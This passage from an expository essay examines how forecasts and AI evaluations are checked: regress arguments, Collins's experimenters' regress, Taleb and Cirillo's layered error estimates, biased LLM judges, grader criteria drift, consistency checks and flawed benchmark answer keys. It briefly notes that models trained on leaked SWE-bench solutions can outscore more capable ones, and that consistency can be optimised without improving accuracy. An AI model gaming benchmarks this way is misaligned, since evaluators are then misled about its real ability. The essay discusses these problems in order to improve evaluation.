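The critics seem to be right about the philosophical problem, but it matters less for forecasting, where nobody proposes to validate a meta-model with an endless chain of checks. The useful part of the reply is the arithmetic, which undermines the strong version of the second premise. If we know roughly how often a forecast is right when a check holds and when it fails, we can learn something from the check even though nobody has verified it.

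### Calculating a probability and having a reason

Podlaskowski and Smith (2014), in *Probabilistic regresses and the availability problem for infinitism*, object that someone can calculate a claim's probability without having any reason to believe it. They imagine Carl, who is brilliant at conditional probabilities but can't grasp some of the concepts in the reasons for a claim. Given the right numbers, he could work out how probable the claim is without understanding what supports it. They think he would not be justified in believing it.

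Atkinson and Peijnenburg agree about Carl. They think giving probabilistic reasons involves some calculation, but calculating isn't enough. They add that a person usually needs only a few reasons, because the more distant ones hardly affect the answer. Podlaskowski and Smith had already considered this defence and replied that if the distant claims needn't be available to anyone, they aren't reasons, and the view is no longer infinitism.

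A meta-model is in much the same position as Carl, because it can output 78.6% without containing any information about why forecasts tend to be right on such days. If a bridge closes, the meta-model may keep giving the same figure. A traffic engineer who knows that the forecasts depend on drivers using the bridge has a reason to stop trusting them that day, before any new outcomes arrive. This is a reason to ask a meta-model's developers why its warning signs should work, as well as how often they have worked.

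### The experimenters' regress

The circular version of the problem also arises in laboratories. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied a dispute over gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory of gravity. The physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them with large metal bars that should vibrate slightly when a wave passes. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing.

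The physicists who disputed Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves had refuted it only if their own detectors were good. A good detector gives the correct result, but the correct result depended on whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, and finding that out required a good detector. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress. According to Perovic's *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (2017), Collins holds that only an agreement from outside the experiments can break it.

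A circle isn't always empty. Suppose that good detectors give the correct result 90% of the time and poor ones 30% of the time. Suppose also that 90% of correct results and 30% of incorrect ones come from good detectors. Let $g$ be the probability that a detector is good and $r$ the probability that its result is correct. Then

$$r = 0.3+0.6g, \qquad g = 0.3+0.6r$$

The only solution is $r = g = 0.75$. So two claims that support each other can both have a definite probability, but the figures of 90% and 30% have to come from somewhere else, and the physicists had no agreed source for them.

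Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, argued in 1994 that physicists can check a gravitational wave detector by calibrating it, which means testing it on a known signal. (Calibration of a forecaster means something different.) They can set a metal bar vibrating with an electrostatic pulse and see whether the detector registers it. A detector that misses such pulses is a poor one whether or not gravitational waves exist.

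Collins replies that one can dispute whether an electrostatic pulse acts on the bar as a gravitational wave would. In his view, Weber could have defended his claim for longer by rejecting this test. Weber could also have rejected tests that used the gravity of moving weights near the bar, because the pull of a nearby weight differs from the effect of a distant wave. Collins adds that he never said Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible.

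Calibration makes disagreement harder, though Collins is right that it can't force anyone to agree. After the test, a physicist who dislikes a result can no longer just call the detector bad. The physicist has to explain why a detector that registers pulses would miss waves, and others can examine that explanation.

Some of the evidence against Weber didn't depend on knowing the correct result. An article in Nautilus mentions a dispute over signals that Weber reported as reaching two detectors at the same moment, although the recordings he compared were made four hours apart. A method that finds simultaneous signals in such recordings is unreliable, whether or not gravitational waves exist. According to the article, physicists had agreed by 1975 that Weber's claim was unsubstantiated.

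Developers can test a meta-model in both ways. To imitate calibration, they can take forecasts that turned out right, shift some of them by an hour, and see whether the meta-model flags the altered ones. Collins's objection applies here too, because planted errors may not resemble real ones. For the other kind of test, they can shuffle the labels, so that each forecast is marked right or wrong according to the result from a random other day, and retrain the meta-model. With nothing to learn, it should do no better than the base rate. If it repeatedly appears to do better, their testing method is flawed.

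## How doubt about an error estimate changes the forecast

Peijnenburg and Atkinson argue that repeated doubt about a probability need not destroy it. Repeated doubt about the size of an error can have much larger effects. In *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, Taleb and Cirillo (2019) calculate how "errors on errors" change a forecast. Every estimate has an error rate, which is itself an estimate with its own error rate, and so on.

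### Adding layers of doubt

Suppose a model forecasts traffic delays, and its errors are normally distributed around zero with an estimated standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 minutes. Suppose also that this estimate is off by a proportion $\varepsilon$, and is as likely to be too high as too low. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the true standard deviation is either 9 or 11 minutes. The expected variance is

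$$\tfrac12\,\sigma^2(1+\varepsilon)^2+\tfrac12\,\sigma^2(1-\varepsilon)^2=\sigma^2(1+\varepsilon^2)$$

In the example, this is (81 + 121)/2 = 101 instead of 100. This tiny change has a larger effect on the chance of extreme delays. The table gives the chances, per million forecasts, that the delay exceeds the forecast by more than a given amount.

| Excess over the forecast | $\sigma$ = 10 | $\sigma$ = 9 | $\sigma$ = 11 | Average of 9 and 11 | Change from $\sigma$ = 10 |
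|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 158,700 | 133,300 | 181,700 | 157,500 | × 0.99 |
| 30 minutes | 1,350 | 429 | 3,193 | 1,811 | × 1.34 |
| 50 minutes | 0.29 | 0.01 | 2.74 | 1.38 | × 4.8 |

The probability of extreme outcomes increases by the largest factor because a very small probability can rise much more than it can fall. If the true figure is 9 minutes, the chance of a 50-minute excess is lower, but it can't fall below zero. If the true figure is 11 minutes, the chance is almost ten times as high.

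For doubt about $\varepsilon$ itself, Taleb and Cirillo multiply by a further factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$. The standard deviation is then 8.1, 9.9 (in two of the four cases) or 12.1 minutes. Each layer multiplies the expected variance by $1+\varepsilon^2$, so after $n$ layers the variance and the fourth moment (the average fourth power of the error, which depends heavily on extremes) are

$$\sigma^2(1+\varepsilon^2)^n \qquad\text{and}\qquad 3\sigma^4(1+6\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon^4)^n$$

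The next table shows how many times as likely extreme outcomes become.

| | $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, 5 layers | $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, 5 layers | $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, 25 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1.0005$\sigma^2$ | 1.05$\sigma^2$ | 1.28$\sigma^2$ |
| Beyond 3 standard deviations | 1.017 | 2.74 | 8.64 |
| Beyond 5 standard deviations | 1.155 | 146 | 5,321 |
| Beyond 10 standard deviations | 7 | $1.09\times10^{12}$ | $3.62\times10^{18}$ |

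These labels differ from those in the 2019 preprint, which swaps the captions of the two tables. Recomputing the first entry with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives about 2.7, not the 1.017 printed under that value. An earlier version, *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past* (Taleb, 2012), has the same numbers with the correct labels.

The largest factors apply to outcomes that remain very rare. Under a normal distribution, the chance of an outcome beyond ten standard deviations is so small that multiplying it by $10^{12}$ raises it to only about one in 120 billion. The factor of 146 matters more because it raises a chance of one in 3.5 million to one in 24,000. About 71% of that new probability comes from one of the 32 equally likely combinations, the one in which all five layers increase the standard deviation.

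Using a slightly wider normal distribution to allow for the doubt would miss most of this effect. A normal distribution with variance 1.05$\sigma^2$ makes an outcome beyond $5\sigma$ only 1.9 times as likely as one with variance $\sigma^2$ does. The average size of the forecast errors wouldn't reveal the problem either, because, as Taleb notes, it doesn't depend on the number of layers. In the example it stays at about 8 minutes.

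The first layer's $\varepsilon$ can be estimated from data. If past errors are independent and normal, a standard deviation estimated from $m$ of them has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{2m}$, which is 10% for 50 outcomes and 1% for 5,000. Further layers depend more on judgments about matters such as whether the past errors were independent and whether conditions have changed since.

### When the doubts add up and when they die out

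If $\varepsilon$ is the same at every layer, the variance grows without limit as layers are added, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Taleb correctly stresses that an error rate of 0.01% is enough for this, but at that rate the variance takes about 69 million layers to double. Even with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, doubling it takes 70 layers, and nobody could name 70 separate reasons to doubt an estimate.

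Very many layers also give a strange forecast. After 1,000 layers with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the expected variance is about 21,000 times the original, but the median standard deviation has fallen from 10 minutes to about four seconds. The forecaster would be claiming that the delay forecast is almost always nearly perfect and very occasionally off by an enormous amount, which someone who doubts the 10-minute estimate is unlikely to mean.

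Taleb and Cirillo also consider doubts that shrink from layer to layer. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the error at layer $i$, the variance is $\sigma^2$ times the product of all the factors $1+\varepsilon_i^2$, and this product has simple bounds:

$$1+\sum_i\varepsilon_i^2 \;\le\; \prod_i(1+\varepsilon_i^2) \;\le\; e^{\sum_i\varepsilon_i^2}$$

So the variance stays finite exactly when the sum of the squared errors does. In one of their examples, the first error is 0.2 and each later one is 0.9 times the one before. The squares add up to 0.21, so the variance must be between 1.21$\sigma^2$ and 1.24$\sigma^2$, and it is 1.23$\sigma^2$. The fourth moment is 9.88$\sigma^4$, compared with 3$\sigma^4$ for the original normal distribution and about 4.5$\sigma^4$ for a normal distribution with the larger variance. This endless series of doubts has a limited effect on the variance but makes extreme outcomes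 clearly more likely.

The variance can grow without limit even if the errors shrink towards zero. With errors of $0.2/\sqrt{i}$, for example, the squares are 0.04, 0.02, 0.0133 and so on, and their sum has no limit. But the variance grows so slowly that after 1,000 layers it is only 1.35$\sigma^2$.

### Why a chain of reasons behaves differently

In a chain of probabilistic reasons, distant reasons hardly matter because each link normally shrinks their influence. In Taleb and Cirillo's main model, each layer of doubt rescales the whole standard deviation, so the fiftieth layer matters as much as the first. The standard deviation also has no upper limit, unlike a probability, which can't go above 1.

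But this difference comes from how they build the layers. Doubt about the size of an error could instead apply only to that error. In the example, the first layer says that the 10 minutes may be off by 1 minute. If that 1 minute may itself be off by a tenth, the error is 0.9 or 1.1 minutes, and the true standard deviation is 8.9, 9.1, 10.9 or 11.1 minutes. The next layer would change these figures by only a hundredth of a minute. In general,

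$$\sigma\big(1\pm\varepsilon(1\pm\varepsilon(1\pm\cdots))\big)$$

has an expected square of

$$\sigma^2(1+\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon^4+\cdots)=\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first doubt raises the variance from 100 to 101, and an endless series of them raises it only to 101.01. The standard deviation can't exceed about 11.1 minutes, so a 50-minute excess becomes at most about 12 times as likely. This version behaves like the chain of reasons, because each doubt has only a tenth of the influence of the one before. Taleb discusses this version in the 2012 paper and calls the result "very mild".

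The phrase "errors on errors" fits this nested version better than the multiplying version, which explodes. The multiplying version makes more sense for separate doubts about the same estimate. The service may have measured too few days, those days may have been unusually quiet, and the road may have changed since. Each of these could make the whole standard deviation too high or too low. But these are a few specific doubts, and they give no reason to expect an endless series of equally large ones.

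### Whether one distribution is enough

Two papers from the 1980s, which went online in 2013, argue that probabilities of probabilities raise no special problem. Kyburg's *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) shows that a single joint distribution can always replace them. As in the example of the coin-making machine, the probability of an event must equal the weighted average of its possible probabilities, because otherwise a bettor could exploit the difference.

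The factors in the tables above come from this kind of averaging. After five layers with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the 32 possible normal distributions combine into one distribution with fatter tails, in which the chance of a delay more than 30 minutes over the forecast is 0.37%. Anyone with this distribution can make every decision about tomorrow's delay without considering the layers again. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, adds that no experiment can distinguish a two-level lottery from an equivalent one-level model.

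Still, the information behind the average is worth keeping. Pearl gives the example of a defective machine that makes 49% of its coins with two heads, 49% with two tails, and the rest fair. The first toss of a new coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. If it does, the chance of heads on the second toss rises to 99%.

Misjudged standard deviations have a similar, weaker effect. If the true standard deviation is the same every day, a delay on Monday that exceeds the forecast by more than 30 minutes raises the chance of another on Tuesday from 0.37% to 1.4%. A forecaster who treated the two days as independent draws from the averaged distribution would miss this increase. Keeping the standard deviation in the model as another unknown solves the problem without requiring a new kind of probability. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) likewise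 derives higher-order probabilities entirely from the original model.

So the objection succeeds once someone has specified every layer, but the data rarely determine how many layers to include. Going from 5 layers to 25 raises the factor for outcomes beyond five standard deviations from 146 to 5,321, even with the same past errors. Taleb and Cirillo don't object to stopping, especially where a long track record supports it. They ask forecasters to declare that the decision to stop is subjective and comes before the statistics. That request seems reasonable, and it applies equally to Elder and colleagues' meta-model setup, which stops at a third model.

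A declared choice of layers can still be a bad one, and outcomes can only partly test it. For a service that makes one forecast a day, the original normal distribution implies a delay more than 30 minutes over the forecast about once every two years, while five layers of doubt with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ imply one about every nine months. Ten years of data would give a fair idea of which is closer. For a delay more than 50 minutes over the forecast, the intervals are about 9,600 years and 65 years. No realistic record could show which of those is closer, even though the choice of layers has its largest effect on the estimated probability of such extreme delays.

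### What a meta-model should report

Moderate doubt about the size of the errors hardly changes the reliability that a meta-model usually outputs. With a tolerance of 15 minutes and a standard deviation of 10 minutes, five layers with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lower the reliability of the delay forecast from 86.6% to 86.4%. With a tolerance of 30 minutes, however, they raise the chance of a miss in either direction from 0.27% to 0.74%. The doubt matters most to users for whom extreme errors are much more harmful than ordinary ones.

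A range gives the user more information than a single figure, even when doubt about the error estimate barely changes that figure. If the true standard deviation is between 9 and 11 minutes, the reliability for the 15-minute tolerance is between 83% and 90%. The doubt doesn't matter to a user who needs 80% reliability, but a user who needs 88% can't be sure of getting it.

To act on such ranges, Loui, Feldman and Kyburg (2013), in *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems*, another paper from the 1980s, suggest starting with a wide, cautious interval. If it doesn't settle the decision, the user tries narrower intervals with a higher risk of error, stopping when that risk becomes intolerable. With the earlier record of only 40 forecasts, the range of two standard errors for accepted forecasts was 63% to 94%, which doesn't settle whether a user who requires 70% should issue the next one.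 One standard error gives 71% to 86%, which favours issuing the forecast, but such an interval misses the true figure about a third of the time. If that is too risky, Loui and colleagues would say that the evidence doesn't support either choice.

*In-sample calibration yields conformal calibration guarantees* (2025) describes a method that produces a band of possible distributions and uses the band's thickness to measure the doubt about which one to issue. Most users don't want a whole band of distributions. The paper suggests sorting the thickness into a few classes, which a meta-model could show next to its reliability estimate. The band narrows as data accumulate, but this is only reassuring if new cases resemble the old ones.

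Taleb and Cirillo derive a convenient approximation for users who need a full distribution of errors. They let the precision, $1/\sigma^2$, follow a gamma distribution, which turns the normal distribution into a Student's t distribution with $2/(e^{S^2}-1)$ degrees of freedom, where $S^2$ is the total variance of the errors in the precision. Five layers with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ give an $S^2$ of about 0.2, which yields nine degrees of freedom.

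They treat the gamma distribution as a cautious lower bound on the risk, because many small errors lead to a lognormal distribution, whose upper tail is heavier. But this seems backwards. Extreme forecast errors occur when the precision is very low, and the gamma distribution has more probability near zero than the lognormal. So the gamma approximation exaggerates the most extreme outcomes and is itself the source of the power-law tails.

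*The Regress of Uncertainty and the Forecasting Paradox* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2025) concludes that "the future is structurally more extreme than the past". This is too strong as a claim about the world. If the estimated standard deviation of 10 minutes happens to be exactly right, the errors will be normally distributed, and a forecast with fatter tails will overstate the extremes. The claim is better as advice to forecasters, who don't know whether their estimate is right. It also gives a testable prediction for a service that covers many roads. If some of the estimated standard deviations are too high and others too low, dividing each new error by its estimate and pooling the results should give a distribution with fatter tails than a normal distribution.

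The model is also optimistic in one respect, because it treats the estimate as equally likely to be too high or too low. Estimates of forecast error are often too low, as with the weather ensembles whose spread was 10% to 18% too small. If errors are normal and the estimated standard deviation is 15% too small, an outcome beyond three estimated standard deviations is about four times as likely as the estimate implies. This effect is larger than that of five layers of balanced doubt at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and a forecaster can detect it much sooner from past outcomes. A forecaster with limited time should therefore correct any known bias in the error estimate before adding layers of doubt.

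## Checking model outputs with models, labels and reviewers

A forecast of five o'clock traffic can be scored at five o'clock, but there is no set time when events will show whether a summary of a medical record or a piece of business advice was right. Someone has to decide what counts as correct and who will check it. Each checker may also need checking, and in practice evaluators stop at another model, a human grader, an answer key or an independent reviewer. All of these make mistakes, and the more accurate ones usually cost more.

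### Language models as judges

The cheapest checker is a second language model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper on the practice, gives two reasons for using one: human ratings are expensive, and open-ended questions rarely have a reference answer that a simple program could compare with the output. The judge can pick the better of two answers or score one answer at a time. Comparing every pair of models scales poorly, since 10 models make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Single scores avoid this problem, but they are likely to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge changes.

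*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys newer judges that reach a verdict through explicit checking steps. It also notes that developers now use judges' verdicts to filter training data and to reward models during training, so a judge's mistakes can end up in the next model.

Suppose a judge scores two models, A and B, on the same questions. It accepts 95% of right answers from either model. It also accepts some wrong answers, many more from B than from A, because B tends to make the same mistakes as the judge.

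| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 80% | 75% |
| Right answers the judge accepts | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 10% | 60% |
| Score from the judge | 78% | 86% |

A's score is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78, and B's is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.86. B, the weaker model, scores eight points higher. Collecting more verdicts would only make the evaluator more certain of the wrong ranking.

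Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge can even reverse a ranking completely. Suppose a judge gets 70% of a set of two-answer questions right and marks a model's answer as correct if it matches its own. Two stronger models get all of those questions right and some of the others too, for totals of 80% and 90%. Both match the judge on the 70% it gets right. On the other 30%, a model matches the judge only when the model is also wrong. The 80% model is wrong on 20% of the questions, so it scores 90%. The 90% model is wrong on only 10%, so it scores 80%, and a perfect model would score 70%.

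Judges' errors also distort real rankings. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to judge ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama answers 79% of the questions correctly, yet its ranking of the ten models differed greatly from the true one. The researchers then simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made random errors, and it preserved the ranking almost perfectly. A judge with many random errors can therefore rank models better than one with fewer errors that favour some models over others.

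A judge's rate of agreement with human experts, which developers usually quote, is therefore a poor guide. The judge in the table agrees with the true labels on 94% of A's answers and 81% of B's, or 88% on average. That is slightly better than the 85% that Dorner and colleagues cite for agreement with experts on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. If a judge agrees with the true labels a share $r$ of the time, its score for a model can be off by as much as $1-r$ in either direction. With 95% agreement for every model, the judge is certain to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 10 points, and leading models often differ by two or three.

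### How many true labels a judge can save

An evaluator can correct a biased judge by obtaining true labels for a small random sample of answers. If $\tilde s$ is the judge's score for an answer (1 or 0) and $s$ is the true one, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j)$$

The first term averages the judge's scores over many answers. The second estimates the judge's bias from the $n$ answers with true labels. For model B, the first term would be about 86% and the second about −11 points, which add up to the correct 75%.

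The correction removes the bias, but the second term is noisy when $n$ is small. Dorner and colleagues calculate how many true labels the judge's verdicts can replace. A version of this estimate that gives the verdicts the best possible weight is as precise as one from true labels alone with up to

$$\tau=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as many labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $s$ and $\tilde s$. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.67 for A and 0.19 for B. With unlimited free verdicts, 100 true labels would do the work of about 306 for A but only 124 for B. The judge saves the least on the model whose mistakes it shares, which is also the one whose score needs the most correction.

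The main result concerns judges that are no better than the model they judge, as is usual when a new model comes out. If the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 and $\tau$ is at most 2, so even an unlimited number of verdicts can replace at most half of the true labels.

Counting errors shows why. Suppose the model gets 90 answers out of 100 right and the judge also makes 10 mistakes on them. At best, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 10 right ones. Even then, half of the 20 answers it rejects are right. This gives a $\rho^2$ of 0.44 and a $\tau$ of 1.8. The full proof covers every other way to distribute the judge's mistakes and shows that $\tau$ never exceeds 2, and that it approaches 2 only as both judge and model become nearly perfect.

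The result covers every correction method that is unbiased and treats the two scores as a black box, without modelling which questions are hard. It assumes that each answer is either right or wrong and that the labelled answers are a random sample. Judges that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts do somewhat better, but the limit of 2 still holds for the correction method above under a similar condition.

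In the experiments, the possible savings on MMLU stayed below a factor of 2, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, they never reached a factor of 2. These models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are involved.

The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 4. Checking whether a program runs is usually easier than writing it, so judges should save more labels there than on general knowledge, where a judge that can't produce the answer can't recognise it either. The judge can also be allowed to abstain when its confidence is low, but Dorner and colleagues warn that this can introduce a new bias if it abstains more often on some models' answers than on others'.

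*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach and builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. If the judge accepts a share $p$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, and gives the model a score of $o$, the model's true accuracy is

$$b=\frac{o-f}{p-f}$$

For model B this gives (0.8625 − 0.60)/(0.95 − 0.60) = 75%. If we had measured $f$ on A's answers and assumed the same 10% for B, we would have gotten 90%. If we know only that $f$ for B is between 50% and 70%, B's accuracy could be anywhere from 65% to 81%, and we can't say whether it beats A. The paper has a version that lets the error rates vary between kinds of output, but it helps only if we have good estimates of those rates, which usually requires more true labels.

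### Who scores the judge

Because true labels are expensive, researchers sometimes use models to supply them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) measured how well a judge model agreed with quality scores for 54 directories of code. Human experts scored 15 of the directories, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. The results therefore mostly measure agreement between models. Since all the models came from the same family, they may make the same mistakes, as model B and its judge did. The paper calls this a real weakness.

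*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what information a judge needs, also used a small language model for part of the scoring, and no human audited any of its decisions. But for every claim that depends on this model, the paper reports another result that doesn't, and recommends giving that result more weight. This seems a sensible compromise when a full human audit would cost too much.

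Human evaluation has its own problems. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts assess how language models handle executive decisions, calls human evaluation the best method for open-ended tasks, but says that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Adding newer models to the comparison also gets harder over time because the original experts are no longer available.

### Graders who change their criteria

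Human graders can also change their minds about what they are grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool to help developers check the judges they use. A language model suggests criteria, such as "contains no hashtags", and writes several tests for each one, as code or as instructions to a judge. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then keeps the tests that best match the user's marks.

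The researchers first tried the method on two sets of outputs that they had graded themselves, giving EvalGen 16 of the grades from each. On summaries of medical calls, the selected tests caught 33% of the bad outputs and wrongly failed 10% of the good ones. On product descriptions, they caught 73% of the bad outputs but wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. An automatic method that didn't ask a human to choose the criteria caught only 49% of the bad descriptions while wrongly failing the same share of good ones. Human input helped on one of the two tasks, but neither set of tests was good enough to replace the grader.

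Shankar and colleagues then watched nine experienced developers use the tool. Most worked on a prompt for finding the names of well-known people, companies and other entities in tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria, which the researchers call "criteria drift". Some added a criterion when they noticed a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided to pass outputs in which most of the items were proper nouns. One of these two also mentioned giving bad grades only to be consistent with earlier ones.

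Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would stop changing if people graded for longer, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs they saw, and a new model would produce different ones. They compare grading to the law, where courts keep having to refine their standards as new cases arise. Their study can't answer the question, because it had only nine people working for up to 40 minutes.

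Some of this drift is an improvement. A grader who discovers that a model invents names has found a gap in the earlier criteria. Loosening a rule because the model keeps breaking it is more worrying, since the model's errors then influence the standard people use to judge it. Drift also makes comparisons unfair if the rules change between grading one model and grading the next.

A practical remedy is to let graders revise the criteria on one set of outputs, then freeze the criteria and have them grade a fresh set from both models in random order. This requires more grading, and the frozen criteria may still miss a kind of mistake that appears only in the fresh set. Dorner and colleagues take the true labels as given, so their calculations can't correct for a grader whose standard for what counts as true has changed.

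### Explanations that reassure

Evaluators often receive a written explanation with a forecast, meant to help them spot a bad one. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations help, using forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, acted as the evaluators. They also wrote the explanations, based on figures showing how much each input had contributed to the forecast.

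To produce unreliable forecasts, the researchers lowered the recorded past consumption in the cold season and raised it in the warm season. The evaluators saw the inputs, the forecast, the contributions and the primary model's average accuracy, and had to judge whether the forecast was reliable.

| | Normal forecasts flagged as unreliable | Distorted forecasts flagged as unreliable |
|---|---|---|
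| Without an explanation | 5% | 30% |
| With an explanation | 1.7% | 15% |

Explanations halved the share of distorted forecasts that the evaluators caught. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the explanations gave false reassurance because they described the distorted inputs as if those inputs made sense.

But the evaluators also flagged fewer normal forecasts. The odds of a flag fell by a factor of about 3 for normal forecasts and 2.4 for distorted ones. So the explanations seem to have made the evaluators less likely to flag forecasts of either kind, but not much worse at telling the two kinds apart. This comparison is rough because normal forecasts received only ten flags in total. If it is right, telling evaluators to flag more readily might recover the lost detections, though with more false alarms.

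In another experiment, the evaluators estimated which of four ranges each forecast's error fell into. They were right 39% of the time with an explanation and 42% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The errors of 29 of the 60 forecasts were in the same range, so always choosing that range would have been right 48% of the time. Because the evaluators did worse than this, their results provide little evidence about whether explanations would help more capable evaluators.

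The researchers also replaced some explanations with ones written for a different week. Accuracy was 48% with the right explanation, 46% with the wrong one and 45% with none. The evaluators' stated confidence was about the same with either explanation, which suggests that they made little use of the content. People may react differently, but we can't tell how from this study.

### Checking forecasts against each other

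Some checks on a forecast need neither a judge nor an outcome. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a road will be jammed at five o'clock and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that it won't be. The true probabilities add up to 100%, so at least one forecast must be off by 10 points or more, though this check can't show which one.

Correcting the inconsistency by changing both 60% forecasts to 50% lowers their total squared error from 0.52 (0.36 + 0.16) to 0.50, whether or not there is a jam. A bettor could also exploit the inconsistency by selling two tickets for 60 cents each to someone relying on the model's forecasts, one that pays a dollar if there is a jam and one that pays a dollar if there isn't. The bettor collects $1.20, pays out $1 and keeps 20 cents either way.

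*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency. Its system generates sets of logically related questions, puts them to a forecasting model and checks whether the answers are consistent. Some checks involve conditional probabilities. For example, if a model forecasts a 10% chance that a bridge will close and an 80% chance of a traffic jam if it does, it should also forecast an 8% chance of both.

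Paleka and colleagues found that the consistency of forecasting systems correlated with their Brier scores on questions with known outcomes. Consistency can therefore help to compare systems on questions about the distant future that can't be scored yet. But we can't tell from a correlation across systems how reliable any single forecast is.

Forecasts can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. A model that gives a 5% chance of a jam and a 95% chance of a clear road every day passes the first check, even if the road is jammed on 30% of days. Any probability distribution, including one learned before a bridge closed, passes every check of this kind. The correlation could also weaken if developers optimised for consistency. They could ask the model only for the chance of a jam and subtract it from 100% to get the other forecast. This would remove the contradiction without making the jam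 forecast any more accurate.

### Errors in the answer key

For mathematics and programming, evaluators can replace the judge with an answer key or an automatic test. These are fast and give the same result every time, but the people who write them can make mistakes.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems published by the research organisation Epoch AI. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version, described on its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. If every error had made the answer in the key wrong, a model that solved all the problems would have scored 58%. Some errors were probably less serious, so the highest possible score may have been higher. Even so, errors in the answer key could have caused some of the models' apparent failures.

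OpenAI found similar faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems in which models repair real software and tests check the repairs. It is called "Verified" because human programmers screened the problems in 2024. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

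Starting with the problems that models fail is efficient, because when a strong model disagrees with the answer key, the key may be wrong. But this method can't find the opposite error, a test that accepts wrong solutions. Models would appear to solve such a problem, so nobody would review it. Checking a random sample of the problems that models passed would help estimate how common this error is.

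OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A flawed test can reject correct solutions that differ from the expected one, so a model that remembers the expected solution can outscore a more skilled model that doesn't.

Both audits left some doubt about whether the checker was impartial. Epoch corrected its own benchmark, and OpenAI had helped to create SWE-bench Verified and competes on it with its own models. The people who know a benchmark best often have a stake in the result. Their findings may still be right, but their stake is a reason to publish the disputed problems so that others can check them.

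### Independent review in banks

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance for banks on models, known as SR 11-7. It said that the people who validate a model should generally not be those who built or use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes.

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. The new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

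The guidance keeps the central idea of SR 11-7, "effective challenge". Reviewers need the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on how the bank is organised. This is less of a change than it may seem, because SR 11-7 already treated independence as a way to get the incentives right rather than an end in itself.

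A separate department may still share the developers' blind spots. Suppose developers leave a serious fault in 20% of their models. If a reviewer catches 70% of these faults, 6% of all the models go into use with a serious fault. If the reviewer learned from the same textbooks as the developers, relies on the same data and catches only 20% of the faults, that figure rises to 16%. The two reviewers could be equally honest and distant from the developers in the organisation, but the second has the same weakness as the judge that accepted model B's mistakes.

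Independence therefore requires different sources of error as well as different incentives. A reviewer with different data, or with a model built on different principles, is more likely to notice what the developers missed. The guidance warns that several models may depend on the same assumptions or data, but it does not extend this warning to reviewers. A bank could test its reviewers by planting known faults, but, as in the experimenters' regress, the planted faults may not resemble real ones.

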